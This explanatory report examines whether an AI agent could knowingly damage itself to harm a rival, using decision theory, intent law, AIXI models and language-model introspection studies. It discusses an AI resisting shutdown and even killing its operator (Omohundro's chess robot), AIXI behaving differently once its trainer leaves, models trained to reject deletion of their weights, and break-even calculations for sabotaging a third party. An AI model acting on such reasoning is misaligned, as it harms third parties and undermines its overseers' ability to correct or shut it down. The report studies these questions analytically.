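# Whether a self-aware AI system could knowingly harm itself in order to harm a third party

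## The question and the terms it needs

An AI system knowingly harms itself in order to harm a third party when it understands that an act will leave it worse off and does it because the act will harm someone else. People do this in strikes and price wars. Whether an AI system could do it depends on how the system chooses among its options. Most of the tools for answering the question come from fields older than AI: decision theory, which studies the choices of a single agent; game theory, which studies choices that depend on one another; and the philosophy of deterrence.

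Suppose an AI agent, A, runs machines for a company and shares a power line with a rival, B. A can cause a fault on the line that would reduce its own capacity (the amount of work its machines can do) by 4 units and B's by 8. If A leaves the line alone, neither loses any capacity. When would A cause the fault, knowing both numbers?

If A cares only about its own capacity, and the fault has no further consequences, the answer is never, because A would lose 4 units and gain nothing. Any other answer requires that A care about something else or that the fault have later consequences.

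### Agents, principals and third parties

The word "agent" has two meanings, and both fit A. In decision theory, an agent is a system that chooses actions by their expected effect on its goals. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to tell such systems from other causes. Roughly, a system is an agent if a change in how its actions affect the world would lead it to change its policy, the rule that determines what it does in every situation it may meet. A corroded fuse can black out both A and B, but it isn't an agent, because it would still blow if B had moved to another line. If A stops causing faults once B has moved, A is an agent in this sense, and B's loss probably influenced its choice.

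In law, an agent is somewho acts on behalf of another, the principal. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) describes agency law as involving three players, because the principal and agent also deal with third parties. AI developers have borrowed these terms. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says Claude's principals are Anthropic itself, the operators who build on its programming interface, and the end users. A third party is anyone other than the AI agent and its principal. In the power-line example, the principal is the company that A works for, and B is a third party.

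The legal sense complicates self-damage, which is a loss to the agent's own running, capacities, resources or goals that follows from its own act. A's machines belong to the company, so damage to them is a loss to the company as well. An agent owes its principal loyalty, and *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) includes in this a duty to refrain from acts that may injure the principal's enterprise. A would breach that duty if it wrecked 4 units of capacity on its own initiative and for no benefit. The company might instead order the fault. Agency law covers that possibility too, and *AI Agents and the Law* argues that third parties could not trust agents at all if principals could keep the gains from their agents' dealings and disown the harms. Who gave the order matters a great deal for blame, but it does not change the figures of 4 and 8.

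### Goals and expected utility

An agent wants a terminal goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal for what it leads to. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot whose task is to fetch coffee. To do this, it must acquire beans, work the espresso machine and resist attempts to switch it off before it has finished. Getting the coffee is its terminal goal, while acquiring beans and staying switched on are instrumental goals. A's capacity is most naturally seen as instrumental too, because A keeps its machines running to fill orders. If so, whether A gives up 4 units depends on what it gets in return.

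Utility is a number for how good an outcome is by all of the agent's preferences, including any that it has about others. Where the outcome is uncertain, an agent can weight the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results, which gives the expected utility of the act. Suppose that A's utility is simply its capacity, and that with B's machines down there is a 0.5 chance that A's company wins an order that pays for 10 units of new capacity. For causing the fault A then gets

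0.5 × 10 − 4 = 1,

and for leaving the line alone it gets 0. An agent that maximises expected utility causes the fault. At a chance of 0.4 it would break even, and below that it would leave the line alone. A needs no ill will towards B for any of this. To write that A "wants" an outcome is to say only that the outcome raises A's utility, and nothing about feelings follows.

### Side effect, price and means

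A's loss of 4 units can stand in different relations to B's loss of 8.

The harm may be a foreseen side effect. Suppose a surge is about to destroy A's most valuable machine and A trips the line to save it. A foresees that it will lose 4 units elsewhere and that B will lose 8, but it would trip the line even if B were not on the line.

The self-harm may be a loss the system accepts in order to harm the third party. Suppose A trips the line because B will lose 8 units. A's own loss of 4 units doesn't further that aim, and A accepts it only because no available fault would hit B alone.

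A's harm to itself may instead be the means of harming B. If the wiring is changed, some of A's machines could steady the voltage on the line, and B's machines could fail when the voltage drops. A then shuts down 4 units of its own capacity, the voltage falls, and B loses 8. A can't carry out this plan without harming itself, because its own loss causes B's.

Ward and colleagues offer a test that separates these cases by behaviour. It is partly a response to the computer scientist Murray Shanahan, who warned against loose talk of what AI systems believe or intend. In their first and simplest formulation, an agent intends an outcome of its act if some other act would be just as good for the agent once it was guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. For example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He intended to get the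 money, because he would leave the garage standing if the insurer were going to pay him anyway. He did not intend to destroy the car, because he would still light the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

In A's case, if there is a surge on the line, A trips the line to save its machine even when B is guaranteed to lose 8 units anyway. If A's aim is to make B lose, the same guarantee gives A no reason to cause the fault, so it keeps its 4 units. A therefore intends B's loss only in the second case. To test whether A also intends its own loss, we can assume that it will lose 4 units whatever it does. If that loss was only a side effect of harming B, A now has more reason to cause the fault, because harming B no longer adds to its losses. If the loss was the means of harming B, A doesn't need to act, because its machines will go down anyway, the voltage will drop and B will lose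 8 units. A intends its own damage only when the damage is the means.

Philosophers have found it hard to separate side effects from means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* covers the moral principle that one may sometimes cause a harm as a side effect of a good end when one may not cause it as a means to that end. In one of its examples, a soldier throws himself on a live grenade. On the traditional view, he intends to shield the others and merely foresees his own death. Shelly Kagan objects that if somebody else had shoved the soldier onto the grenade, we would certainly say that person intended the harm as a means, and that we should say the same when the soldier does it himself. The general difficulty is called the problem of closeness, because some harms are so close to the chosen means that calling them side effects seems artificial.

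The behavioural test does not remove this difficulty. One could insist that A intended only to switch its machines off, and that the lost capacity came with that. Whether the test counts the loss as intended then depends on whether the modeller treats "machines off" and "capacity lost" as one event or two. For predicting A, though, the label matters less than what would change its choice. A device that kept A's machines running through any disturbance would let A attack B without the loss if the loss was only a side effect, but would make the attack impossible if the loss was the means.

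### Causing, knowing and wanting

Causing a loss means only doing something that leads to it. A software error in A could trip the line, and A would have caused 12 units of damage without knowing it. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a model statute that many American states have adapted, a person acts "knowingly" with respect to a result when aware that the conduct is practically certain to cause it, and "purposely" when the result is their conscious object. Recklessness, which ranks below both, is the conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk. If A puts the chance of hitting its own machines at 30 per cent and goes ahead, it risks damaging them but does not knowingly damage them under these definitions.

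A person can knowingly cause a result without wanting it, or want a result without expecting it. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) takes an example of the first from the Law Commission of England and Wales, in which a man puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance. He does not aim to kill the passengers, but he knows that they are virtually certain to die if the bomb explodes. The bomb may well fail, and a definition that the Commission put forward in 1993 allows for this by asking what the person knows will happen if he succeeds in his purpose. In the same way, A can knowingly damage itself with a fault that has only an even chance of taking hold, provided A knows that it will lose 4 units if the fault does take hold. In the opposite case, an assassin fires from so far away that he expects to miss. If he kills his target, he has killed purposely, though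 he was far from certain of the result.

A person can cause something they want without knowing it. In an example that Ward and colleagues discuss, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to murder him, loses control of the car out of nerves and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis did not kill his uncle intentionally, because he did not know who was in the road. An AI agent could make a mistake of this kind about itself. If A trips a breaker to hurt B, and its picture of the line does not show that its own machines are behind the same breaker, it damages itself unknowingly. An agent's self-model is the part of its picture of the world that represents the agent itself. To harm itself knowingly, A needs a self-model good enough for it to foresee the harm to itself as well as the harm to B.

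An agent can also intend something it does not want for its own sake. Ashton gives the lawyers' example of a dental patient who does not desire a painful extraction but aims at it to get rid of a toothache. An English court similarly found that a man who bribed a mayor to expose corruption had intended to corrupt a public official, because his plan depended on it. An A that shuts down its own machines to lower the voltage intends the shutdown in this sense, even if it ranks the shutdown, taken alone, as a pure loss.

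Ashton is hopeful that foresight will be easier to establish in algorithms than in people, because one can read an algorithm's estimates directly. This holds for a planner that computes an explicit forecast for each option, but less well for a large neural network, whose forecasts, if it makes any, may be spread across many internal values. Ashton also points out that some systems, trained by model-free reinforcement learning, learn which actions score well without explicitly predicting any outcome. Such a system could learn to trip the line whenever B is busy without ever representing either loss, and it would be hard to say that it did so knowingly.

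### Whether an agent can lose by its own choice

One could object that the question is empty because no agent ever really harms itself. On this view, an agent always prefers what it chooses, so if A chooses to cause the fault, it must be better off by its own standards.

Amartya Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, describes how economists arrived at a version of this view. When a person chooses x over y, they say the person has revealed a preference for x, and they define the person's utility as a numerical representation of such preferences. Under these definitions, Sen observes, one can hardly avoid maximising one's own utility except by being inconsistent, and this is as true of a "raving altruist" as of an egoist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* (2002) points out that if self-interest is the satisfaction of all one's preferences, then the theory that everyone acts from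 self-interest is trivially true, and no observation could refute it. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade and one who pushes a comrade onto it to save himself both do what they most desire, so under the trivial theory they are equally selfish.

Distinguishing an agent's material payoff from its utility resolves the objection. Material payoff is what the agent gains or loses in resources or capacity, regardless of how it values others' gains and losses. For A, this is −4 if nothing else follows from the fault. Utility also depends on the agent's preferences. If A cares only about its own capacity, its utility is −4 and it leaves the line alone. If A counts every unit B loses as a unit gained, its utility is −4 + 8 = 4 and it causes the fault. If A counts B's losses as its own, its utility is −4 − 8 = −12. The material payoff is −4 in all three cases. The objection is therefore correct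 about utility, since a consistent agent does not choose what it ranks lower, but it does not apply to material payoff. An agent can lose materially and gain utility from the same act, and the question of self-damage is about agents that do.

This answer could be abused. The reference article *social preferences* says that economists long "reacted allergically" to anything but material self-interest, and with good reason, because a theorist who can add any term to an agent's utility can potentially explain everything. A preference about B is worth adding only if it also predicts choices other than the one that suggested it. If A counts B's losses one for one, it should also give up 4 units to make B lose 8 in some quite different way, and it should leave the line alone when the fault would make B lose only 3. Sen thought that such consistency checks were difficult with people, because an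 observer cannot easily tell an inconsistency from a change of taste between choices. They are easier with software, at least in principle, because a researcher can restart an agent from the same saved state and change only the numbers.

Given both accounts, A could have fairly few reasons for causing the fault. A may want to remove B as an obstacle, as when B's lost capacity wins A's company an order. It may act from spite, which is a terminal preference for frustrating what B wants. It may have threatened B with the fault and now carry out the threat, either because it has committed itself to doing so or because it wants others to believe its future threats. Or it may cause the fault as a costly signal, to show that it can bear a loss that a weaker agent could not.

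These motives can also work together. Ward and colleagues describe a woman who gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to reduce her tax, and who would keep her money if she got only one of those benefits. Suppose that an order won from B is worth 3 units to A and a reputation for toughness is worth 2. Neither alone would make up for the 4 units A loses from the fault, but the two together would. Somebody who checked A's motives one at a time would wrongly conclude that A had no sufficient reason to touch the line.

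## What an AI system must know about itself to harm itself knowingly

An AI system can harm itself knowingly only if its self-model lets it foresee its own loss. How good the self-model has to be depends on what the system could lose, and it isn't obvious what counts as part of a software system.

### What an AI system can damage

At any moment A runs as a process on some machine, working on a particular job with particular input text. This running copy computes with A's weights, the numbers set by training and stored in a file, and many copies can run from the same file. A may also keep a memory, such as notes on which orders B has taken, and a crash could wipe the notes but leave the file intact. A's abilities can decline even if nothing is deleted. If someone compresses the weights to fit them on cheaper machines, A may keep running but make more mistakes. The 4 units of capacity in the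 power-line example are a resource that A uses, not part of A itself. A can also lose its goals, for example if the company responds to the fault by retraining it to pursue different ones. If A has welfare, meaning that things can go well or badly for A itself, an act could harm that welfare and leave everything else intact.

An event often destroys one copy of an AI system but leaves the other copies, and the file they run from, intact. Suppose a thousand copies of A run from the same file, and one of them burns out its own machine to take down a machine of B's. This destroys the copy, shrinks the group by 0.1 per cent and leaves the file unchanged. Whether it was self-destruction depends on whether "A" means the copy, the group or the file. In *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, Ward (2025) raises the same puzzle about OpenAI's GPT-4, asking whether, if it turned out to be a person, each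 copy of its weights would be a separate person or all of them would be the same one.

*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026) defines five things that a model's "I" could refer to, each with a rule for when it ends. A running process ends when it stops, even if someone saves its context and replays it. The weights end when no copy of the file exists. A model family (a line of versions and successors) ends when it has no members left. A goal ends when no system pursues it, and a set of preferences ends when nothing has them. The table applies these rules to three events.

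| What "I" refers to | One of 1,000 copies shuts down | The company deletes all copies of the weights, and a successor from the same family takes over the goal | The company retrains every copy to pursue a new goal and keeps no old file |
|---|---|---|---|
| The running process | Ends, for that copy | Ends | Ends |
| The weights | Continue | End | End |
| The family | Continues | Continues | Continues |
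| The goal | Continues | Continues | Ends, unless another system pursues it |
| The preferences | Continue | Continue if the successor shares them | End if they change too |

Hao and Ho hold that a language model has no natural, unique boundary that would make one row the right one. Anyone who claims that an AI system harmed itself therefore has to specify which of these things it harmed. Predicting what the system will do also requires knowing what its self-model includes as part of the system, and how much the system values whatever survives, which depends on its goals.

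### The least it must know

To harm itself knowingly, an agent must represent itself as a thing in the world, predict that the act will damage that thing, and recognize that the damage will affect what it can do afterwards.

Suppose A has a perfect wiring diagram and knows that breaker 7 feeds machine 12, which runs a scheduling program. A then knows that tripping the breaker would stop the program. But if A doesn't know that it is the program, it can foresee the damage in every detail without knowing that it would be harming itself. A lacks self-locating knowledge. Ward illustrates this with an example from the philosopher John Perry, who saw that someone in a shop was leaving a trail of sugar and then realised that he was making the mess himself. Ward also describes an AI system that knows systems of a certain kind should send their users regular updates, but sends none because it doesn't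 know that it is one of them.

A must not only find itself on the diagram but also use that knowledge when it plans. It might know that it runs on machine 12 and that machine 12 is about to stop, yet still plan to fill orders there the next morning. A would then know that it was damaging itself, but it would plan without using that knowledge or weighing the damage as a loss.

An observer could check whether A's self-model guides its choice by moving A's process from machine 12 to machine 30, telling A about the move, and seeing whether A then treats breaker 7 differently. If A also hands over the next morning's orders before it trips its own breaker, it has connected the damage to its later ability to act.

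Ward counts four abilities as self-awareness: self-location, knowing facts about oneself, introspection (learning about oneself from internal information) and self-reflection, which includes judging one's own aims and changing as a result. A system doesn't need all four to harm itself knowingly. Self-location and knowing facts about itself are enough for any damage that would show up on a diagram, and introspection helps when the damage is hard to see from outside. Self-reflection is unnecessary, because A can know that it will lose 4 units without asking whether its goals are good.

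A does not need to be conscious either. "Self-aware" can mean that there is something it is like to be a system, or only that the system has accurate information about itself and uses it. This report's question needs only the second, functional sense. An A that behaved exactly as if it knew would trip the breaker in the same circumstances as an A that really knew, even if, as some people insist, only a conscious being can know anything. Ward avoids such disputes by using what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, which means describing a system in terms of beliefs and goals when that is useful. Consciousness bears more on whether A has any welfare to lose.

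### AIXI and the anvil problem

Even a highly intelligent agent may not know this much about itself. One reason to think so is AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learning agent.

AIXI deals with its environment in turns. It outputs an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. It doesn't know the rules of the environment, so it considers every computer program that might be turning its actions into its percepts. A program p that is ℓ(p) bits long starts with a weight of 2^−ℓ(p), which gives a 10-bit program about a thousand times the weight of a 20-bit one. After actions a₁…aₜ and percepts e₁…eₜ, the only programs that still count are those that would have produced exactly these percepts. Up to a constant factor, their total weight is

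ξ(e₁…eₜ | a₁…aₜ) = Σ 2^−ℓ(p), over all p for which p(a₁…aₜ) = e₁…eₜ.

AIXI uses these weights to predict the results of every possible course of action, then takes the first step of the one with the highest expected total reward. No computer could carry out the full calculation. A version called AIXItl, which limits the length and running time of the programs, could in principle run on an enormous computer.

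Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe that the game is simulating him. Every program that AIXI considers takes AIXI's actions as its input. Such a program can describe an anvil falling on a computer and a camera going dark, but AIXI still plans as if it will keep choosing its actions in the usual way.

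The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky concluded that an AIXI running on a real computer would eventually drop an anvil on its own head to see what happened. If a hypothesis with enough weight predicts a large reward for dropping the anvil, the experiment looks worthwhile, and AIXI can't weigh the destruction of its own decision-making against that reward.

*The Problem with AIXI* (Bensinger, 2014) presents its argument as a dialogue with Xia, a fictional defender of AIXI. One of Xia's proposed remedies is a device that scans AIXI's transistors so that AIXI can learn how its computations correspond to its hardware. Bensinger replies that AIXI would learn to predict the scanner's readings but would still plan as though nothing could corrupt its memories.

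Xia then proposes a human trainer who presses a punishment button whenever AIXI gets close to a cliff. Bensinger answers that this would teach AIXI what its trainers punish, which may leave out dangers they haven't thought of. AIXI would also learn that punishment comes only when a hand is near the button, so once the trainer has left, a good learner has strong reason to test whether the cliff is still bad.

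Xia also suggests including programs that halt and treating halting as death. But a program that reproduces everything AIXI has seen so far and then halts needs an extra instruction, which makes it longer than the simplest program that carries on. It therefore gets less weight, and AIXI has never experienced death, so no such experience could have corrected the weighting.

Cole Wyeth has since qualified this point in a comment under Bensinger's dialogue. He writes that standard AIXI does give some weight to histories that stop, because some programs run forever without producing another output, and that in some cases this could even be the most plausible hypothesis. Bensinger answered a similar suggestion by saying that a halting program predicts the end of everything, including AIXI, rather than a world that goes on without AIXI. The difference matters for harm to a third party because an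 agent that destroys itself to hurt B has to picture B suffering the loss after the agent is gone.

Hutter doubts that the anvil problem would matter in practice. Wyeth reports in the same discussion that Hutter expects an agent to form a self-model by watching itself act through its camera, much as people see their hand holding a pen. Another commenter imagines AIXI discovering a large computer whose outputs always match its own. AIXI might infer that without this computer its actions would no longer affect what it perceives, and so guard it. Bensinger finds the scenario reasonable but thinks AIXI would regard the computer as a tool and experiment on it more freely than an agent that took the computer to be itself. A third commenter remarks that his children would have maimed or killed themselves long ago if their parents hadn't watched them. Bensinger grants the point. He tells another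 commenter, though, that a newborn would drop an anvil on its head out of ignorance, which experience can cure, whereas some of AIXI's mistakes come from its starting assumptions.

Hutter and Bensinger could both be right, Hutter about AIXI's safety and Bensinger about its understanding. If AIXI guards its computer as a valuable tool, it can also knowingly sacrifice part of that tool, for example by giving up 4 units of capacity to make B lose 8. It cannot knowingly sacrifice the process that makes its choices, because in its model of the world that process is never at risk. Bensinger describes what AIXI lacks as indexical hypotheses, which are hypotheses about where in the world one is. AIXI can consider a world that contains a computer running AIXI, but it cannot consider the hypothesis that it is that computer. A had the same problem with machine 12, and more intelligence would not have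 solved it.

### Putting the agent into its own world

Several researchers have tried to give AIXI a self-model. In *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues define Self-AIXI, an agent that learns to predict its own actions as well as its environment. It keeps a weighted list of policies it might be following, updates the weights as it observes its own actions, and picks the action that looks best, assuming it will keep behaving as predicted. Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI comes to perform as well as AIXI under certain assumptions, including that its own policy is on the list. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) shows how to build lists that meet this condition.

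Catt and colleagues designed Self-AIXI to replace AIXI's exhaustive planning with learning, not to solve the anvil problem. Self-AIXI treats its policy and its environment as independent, so learning how anvils crush metal does not by itself change its forecast of its own choices. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) therefore describes it as having a self-model but not considering itself part of the environment. An A built this way could predict that it will be taking orders tomorrow and also predict, without connecting the two, that machine 12 will be scrap.

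Wyeth and Hutter examine a more direct repair, in which the agent treats its actions and percepts as a single stream and looks for programs that explain both. This agent, joint AIXI, can fail to learn even a world in which each percept copies the action before it. The proof assumes that an adversary picks the actions, though, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether the agent's own choices would ever cause the failure. They view reflective AIXI, which researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed in 2015, more favorably. Ordinary AIXI is harder to compute than any environment it considers, so none of them can contain an exact copy of it. Reflective AIXI relies on an imaginary device, a reflective oracle, that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the oracle. The oracle lets the agent consider environments that contain agents like itself, and learn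 about its own actions as it would about anything else in the world. Wyeth and Hutter's main reservation is that reflective AIXI still has unlimited computing power, so it's unclear how it would think about improving itself.

No real system is an AIXI, but the model shows that an agent can plan well without knowing about itself, though people usually do both. An agent without a self-model can destroy itself, even as part of a clever plan against B, but it can't do so knowingly because its plan doesn't include a forecast of its own destruction.

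### What language models know about themselves

Large language models learn from human writing, which includes a great deal about death and a fair amount about AI, so they can readily describe their own deletion. It is less clear how far these descriptions reflect any knowledge the model has of itself.

Ward found mixed evidence that AI models know about themselves. When researchers asked models questions such as which model they were, the best ones beat chance but did significantly worse than the human baseline. In another experiment, researchers trained models to make high-risk decisions, and the models could then describe this tendency even though the training examples never mentioned it. Ward knew of no tests of self-reflection.

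Later work has focused on introspection. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) inserted the representation of a known concept into a model's activations, the numbers that pass through the model as it processes text, and measured how this changed the model's reports about its own state. In some cases the models detected the insertion and correctly named the concept. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 generally did best. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) uses a different test and finds that leading models have privileged access to their own policies, meaning information about how they will behave that they don't get by inferring it from the outside. Success on one task doesn't carry over easily to another.

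In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that such conclusions are premature. Lindsey's trials were either normal or tampered with, so a model that merely noticed something odd would have scored as well as one that noticed the tampering. Singh and colleagues added trials in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards a concept, without any change to its activations. Four models whose weights anyone can download often reported tampering in these trials too. Singh and colleagues had no access to Claude, the model Lindsey tested, and it might have distinguished the two cases. They would still not accept the conclusion if it had, because a simple rule that flags any internal value above a threshold could detect tampering without monitoring the model's state as such.

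An agent worried about damage would benefit from sensing that something was wrong, even if it couldn't tell what, just as a person who feels ill can stop working without a diagnosis. In *Anosognosia in LLMs*, Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026) looked for this ability by degrading models' weights through quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory. They cut four open-weight models from 16 bits per weight to 8 and to 4, then asked each model, in 240 differently worded questions, whether it had an anomaly, whether it was quantized and how many bits its weights had. The answers at 8 bits were similar to those at 16. At 4 bits they varied with the compression method and showed no consistent pattern, and letting the models see their own writing didn't help.

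The information was nevertheless inside the models, because a simple classifier that read their internal states could tell the three versions apart almost perfectly after the first compressed layer. With training, the models learned to report their own bit-width, but they failed again when Izawa and colleagues used a compression method that the training had not covered. The study is named after a neurological condition in which patients don't recognise their own impairment. Its models were fairly small (8 to 32 billion parameters) and had to answer without reasoning first, so larger systems might do better.

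A model with this blind spot would learn little about self-damage from experience, but it might still foresee the damage. For example, a model about to compress its own weights to 4 bits can work out from what it has read that its accuracy is likely to fall. To harm itself knowingly, it must also know that it runs on those weights and regard damage to them as harm to itself.

Developers can change what a model counts as its own with little training. Hao and Ho trained five versions of each of five open-weight models, one for each definition of "I". Each version learned from 1,200 short exchanges that stated what "I" referred to and when it would end, without expressing any preference or intention. Before this training, the models identified an identical copy as themselves in fewer than 1 per cent of their answers. Afterwards, the versions trained to define "I" as their weights did so in 70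 per cent of answers, while those trained to define it as a running process never did.

The training also changed what the models' choices protected. The versions that identified with their weights became 45 percentage points more likely to reject a plan to delete every copy of those weights. In 74 per cent of cases, they approved a plan to shut down the present deployment, delete its parameters and let an identical one take over. The versions that identified with the running process approved it in only 11 per cent. All these were forced choices in hypothetical scenarios, and Hao and Ho trained each version only once, so nobody knows whether the models would behave this way if they controlled a real breaker.

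If the results carry over to behaviour, a developer who tells a model what it is may also determine which acts the model regards as self-damage. This could even change who counts as a third party. Suppose B runs on the same weights as A, and A identifies with the weights. A would then count the fault as a loss of 12 units to itself, and would see no third party on the line to harm.

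## When self-preservation gives way to another goal

An agent that foresees its own loss must still weigh that loss against its other goals. The weight it gives the loss depends on why it wants to stay intact.

### Survival as a means

Most goals give an AI system a reason to keep running. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, imagines a chess robot that wants only to win as many games as possible against good players. It can't win games while unplugged, so it has a reason to prevent a roboticist from unplugging it. If the roboticist keeps trying, it has a reason to kill him, because nothing in its goal counts against murder. Omohundro (2008) calls such tendencies "drives" and expects them in advanced AI systems of any design, unless something explicitly counteracts them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*,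 calls the general claim the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that intelligent agents with very different final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals, because the same few things help with almost any goal.

In this argument the robot protects itself only because doing so wins games, and it would stop protecting itself if that won more. Suppose it counts wins by any machine, and its power supply could instead run two robots that play equally well. Then the same reasoning that makes it dangerous to the roboticist implies that it should unplug itself.

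According to a summary of Bostrom's argument from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, humans tend to pursue survival as a final goal. But an AI would value survival for its own sake only if its designers or its training had given it that preference.

Survival doesn't help with every goal. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions the goal of using as few resources as possible, and an agent with that goal might do best by switching itself off.

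### The break-even rule

Let U₀ be the amount of its goal that A expects to achieve if it leaves the line alone, and U₁ the amount it expects to achieve if it causes the fault. The fault affects A's goal in two ways. B's loss may help by an amount G, and A's own loss hurts by an amount L, which is whatever the damaged parts would have contributed. Therefore

U₁ = U₀ + G − L,

and A accepts the damage when G is greater than L. At G = L it breaks even.

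In the power-line example, if each unit of A's capacity contributes 1 to its goal, then L = 4. If B would have used its 8 units to take orders from A's company, and this would have set A's goal back by 5, then G = 5 and A gains 1 by causing the fault. The 8 units do not appear in the calculation because A cares about B's capacity only as far as it affects the orders. If the lost orders would have set A's goal back by only 3, A would have left the line alone.

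The same rule covers destruction. Suppose the fault would destroy A completely, A's future work is worth 10 to its goal, and a copy will take over that work with probability 0.9. The expected loss is

L = (1 − 0.9) × 10 = 1,

so A should accept its own destruction for any gain above 1. If it still gains 5 from stopping B, it should go ahead whenever the chance of a takeover is better than even. Without a copy, A would lose 10 and should leave the line alone.

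The copy offsets the loss of A only if it does work that would otherwise go undone. An idle spare can do this, but a copy that is already busy would have to drop its own orders to replace A. The copy must also pursue the same goal. Omohundro accepts that losing one of many copies is less catastrophic, but he expects each copy to go on protecting itself because it's more certain of its own commitment to the goal than of anyone else's. If A is 90 per cent sure that the copy will start and 80 per cent sure that a copy that starts will pursue the goal, the chance that the copy successfully takes over is 0.72 and the expected loss rises to 2.8.

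If A also values survival for its own sake, by an amount S, it accepts certain destruction only when G > L + S. With the copy in place and a gain of 5, A would still destroy itself if S were 3, but not if S were 6. Valuing survival for its own sake therefore raises the gain an agent needs before it will destroy itself, but doesn't rule out self-destruction unless the agent ranks survival above everything else.

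A's choice also depends on what it counts as itself. In Hao and Ho's terms, an A that identifies with its running process loses all 6 when the process stops, but an A that identifies with its weights loses the 6 only if no copy of the file survives. If the chance that no copy survives is 0.1, the second A's expected loss is 1 + 0.6 = 1.6, and it causes the fault.

An agent may still have a reason to survive after it has achieved a goal that can be finished. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) give the example of an agent whose goal is to make at least a thousand paperclips. It can never be completely certain that it has made them, so it may keep counting them or make some spares. Goldstein and Robinson call this entrenchment, and worry that it could eventually bring the agent into competition with humanity for resources.

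By the break-even rule, though, the agent would lose very little by destroying itself. If it is 99.999 per cent confident that it has its paperclips, further checking can add at most 0.001 percentage points. Suppose a rival then appears that has a 1 per cent chance of permanently destroying the paperclips. If the agent could stop the rival only by destroying itself, it should do so, because it would gain about a thousand times as much certainty as it gave up.

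### What death is worth to a reward-maximiser

AIXI maximises reward instead of pursuing a goal like winning chess games or filling orders, so whether it avoids death depends on the rewards it expects.

Because AIXI gives some weight to programs that stop producing output, the probabilities it assigns to its next percept can add up to less than 1. If there are two possible percepts and it gives them 0.6 and 0.3, then 0.1 is missing. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing part as the agent's estimate of the chance that it is about to die. If ν(e | h, a) is the probability of percept e after history h and action a, the chance of death is

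D = 1 − Σ ν(e | h, a), over all possible percepts e.

Death here means that no further percept arrives, so the agent takes no further actions either.

Martin and colleagues prove that an agent maximising expected reward behaves as if death were a permanent state with a reward of 0 on every turn. This is because missing rewards, like rewards of 0, add nothing to the total. The agent therefore has an attitude to death even if nobody programmed one into it.

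Martin and colleagues consider an agent with this attitude that already knows the true probabilities of its environment. If its rewards are never negative, it avoids any action that is certain to kill it immediately, provided some other action is worth more than 0. If its rewards are always negative, it takes such an action as soon as it can, because death is worth 0 and staying alive is worth less.

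This means the agent's choice can change when every reward is shifted by the same amount, which usually makes no difference. Suppose plan X gives a reward of 0.6 per turn for ten turns and plan Y gives 0.4, so their totals are 6 and 4 (ignoring any discount for later rewards). Subtracting 1 from every reward changes the totals to −4 and −6, and the agent still chooses X. Now add plan Z, immediate death, which is worth 0. A dead agent receives no rewards to subtract from, so Z is still worth 0 after the subtraction and goes from the worst plan to the best. More generally, death is the worst possible outcome when rewards are between 0 and 1 and the best when they are between −1 and 0.

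A designer could thus make a self-preserving A self-destructive through what looks like a change of units. If a fault would destroy both A and B, an A with negative rewards would cause the fault in order to destroy itself, and would gain nothing from B's loss.

AIXI doesn't know its environment at the start, and Martin and colleagues show that it becomes ever more confident of surviving, even when its actions are dangerous. For example, a fault might have a 10 per cent chance of killing the agent each time the agent causes one. AIXI can compare this hypothesis with a safe one that makes the same predictions except that the agent always survives. Each time the agent survives a fault, the weight of the dangerous hypothesis relative to the safe one is multiplied by 0.9. If these were the only two hypotheses and began with equal weights, after 20 faults the agent would put its chance of dying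 on the next one at about 1 per cent. The agent can't learn from its own death, which is the observation that would correct this mistake.

AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying goes to 0 in the limit, but only for the course of action it actually takes. An agent that has always stayed away from a cliff may go on believing that jumping would kill it, because staying away gives it no evidence either way. An agent that has attacked B many times and survived is more worrying, because it might risk its existence again without knowing that the risk is high.

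### Harm that comes after the agent is gone

Suppose a fault destroys A immediately and shuts down B's machines an hour later. If A maximises its own reward, B's loss adds nothing to A's total, because A won't be there to be rewarded for it. If A wants its company to win orders, B's loss can be worth 5 to A whether or not A is still running. So a reward-maximiser shouldn't sacrifice itself for harm that comes afterwards unless it has some other reason to die, but an agent with a goal about the world might.

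This is an inference from how the two kinds of agent calculate value, and Martin and colleagues do not discuss harm to third parties. The inference has limits, because a reward-maximiser could accept destruction if it received enough reward first, for instance 12 units now when it could expect only 10 from a longer life. It could also accept a loss of 4 units of capacity, because it would still be running when the benefits arrived.

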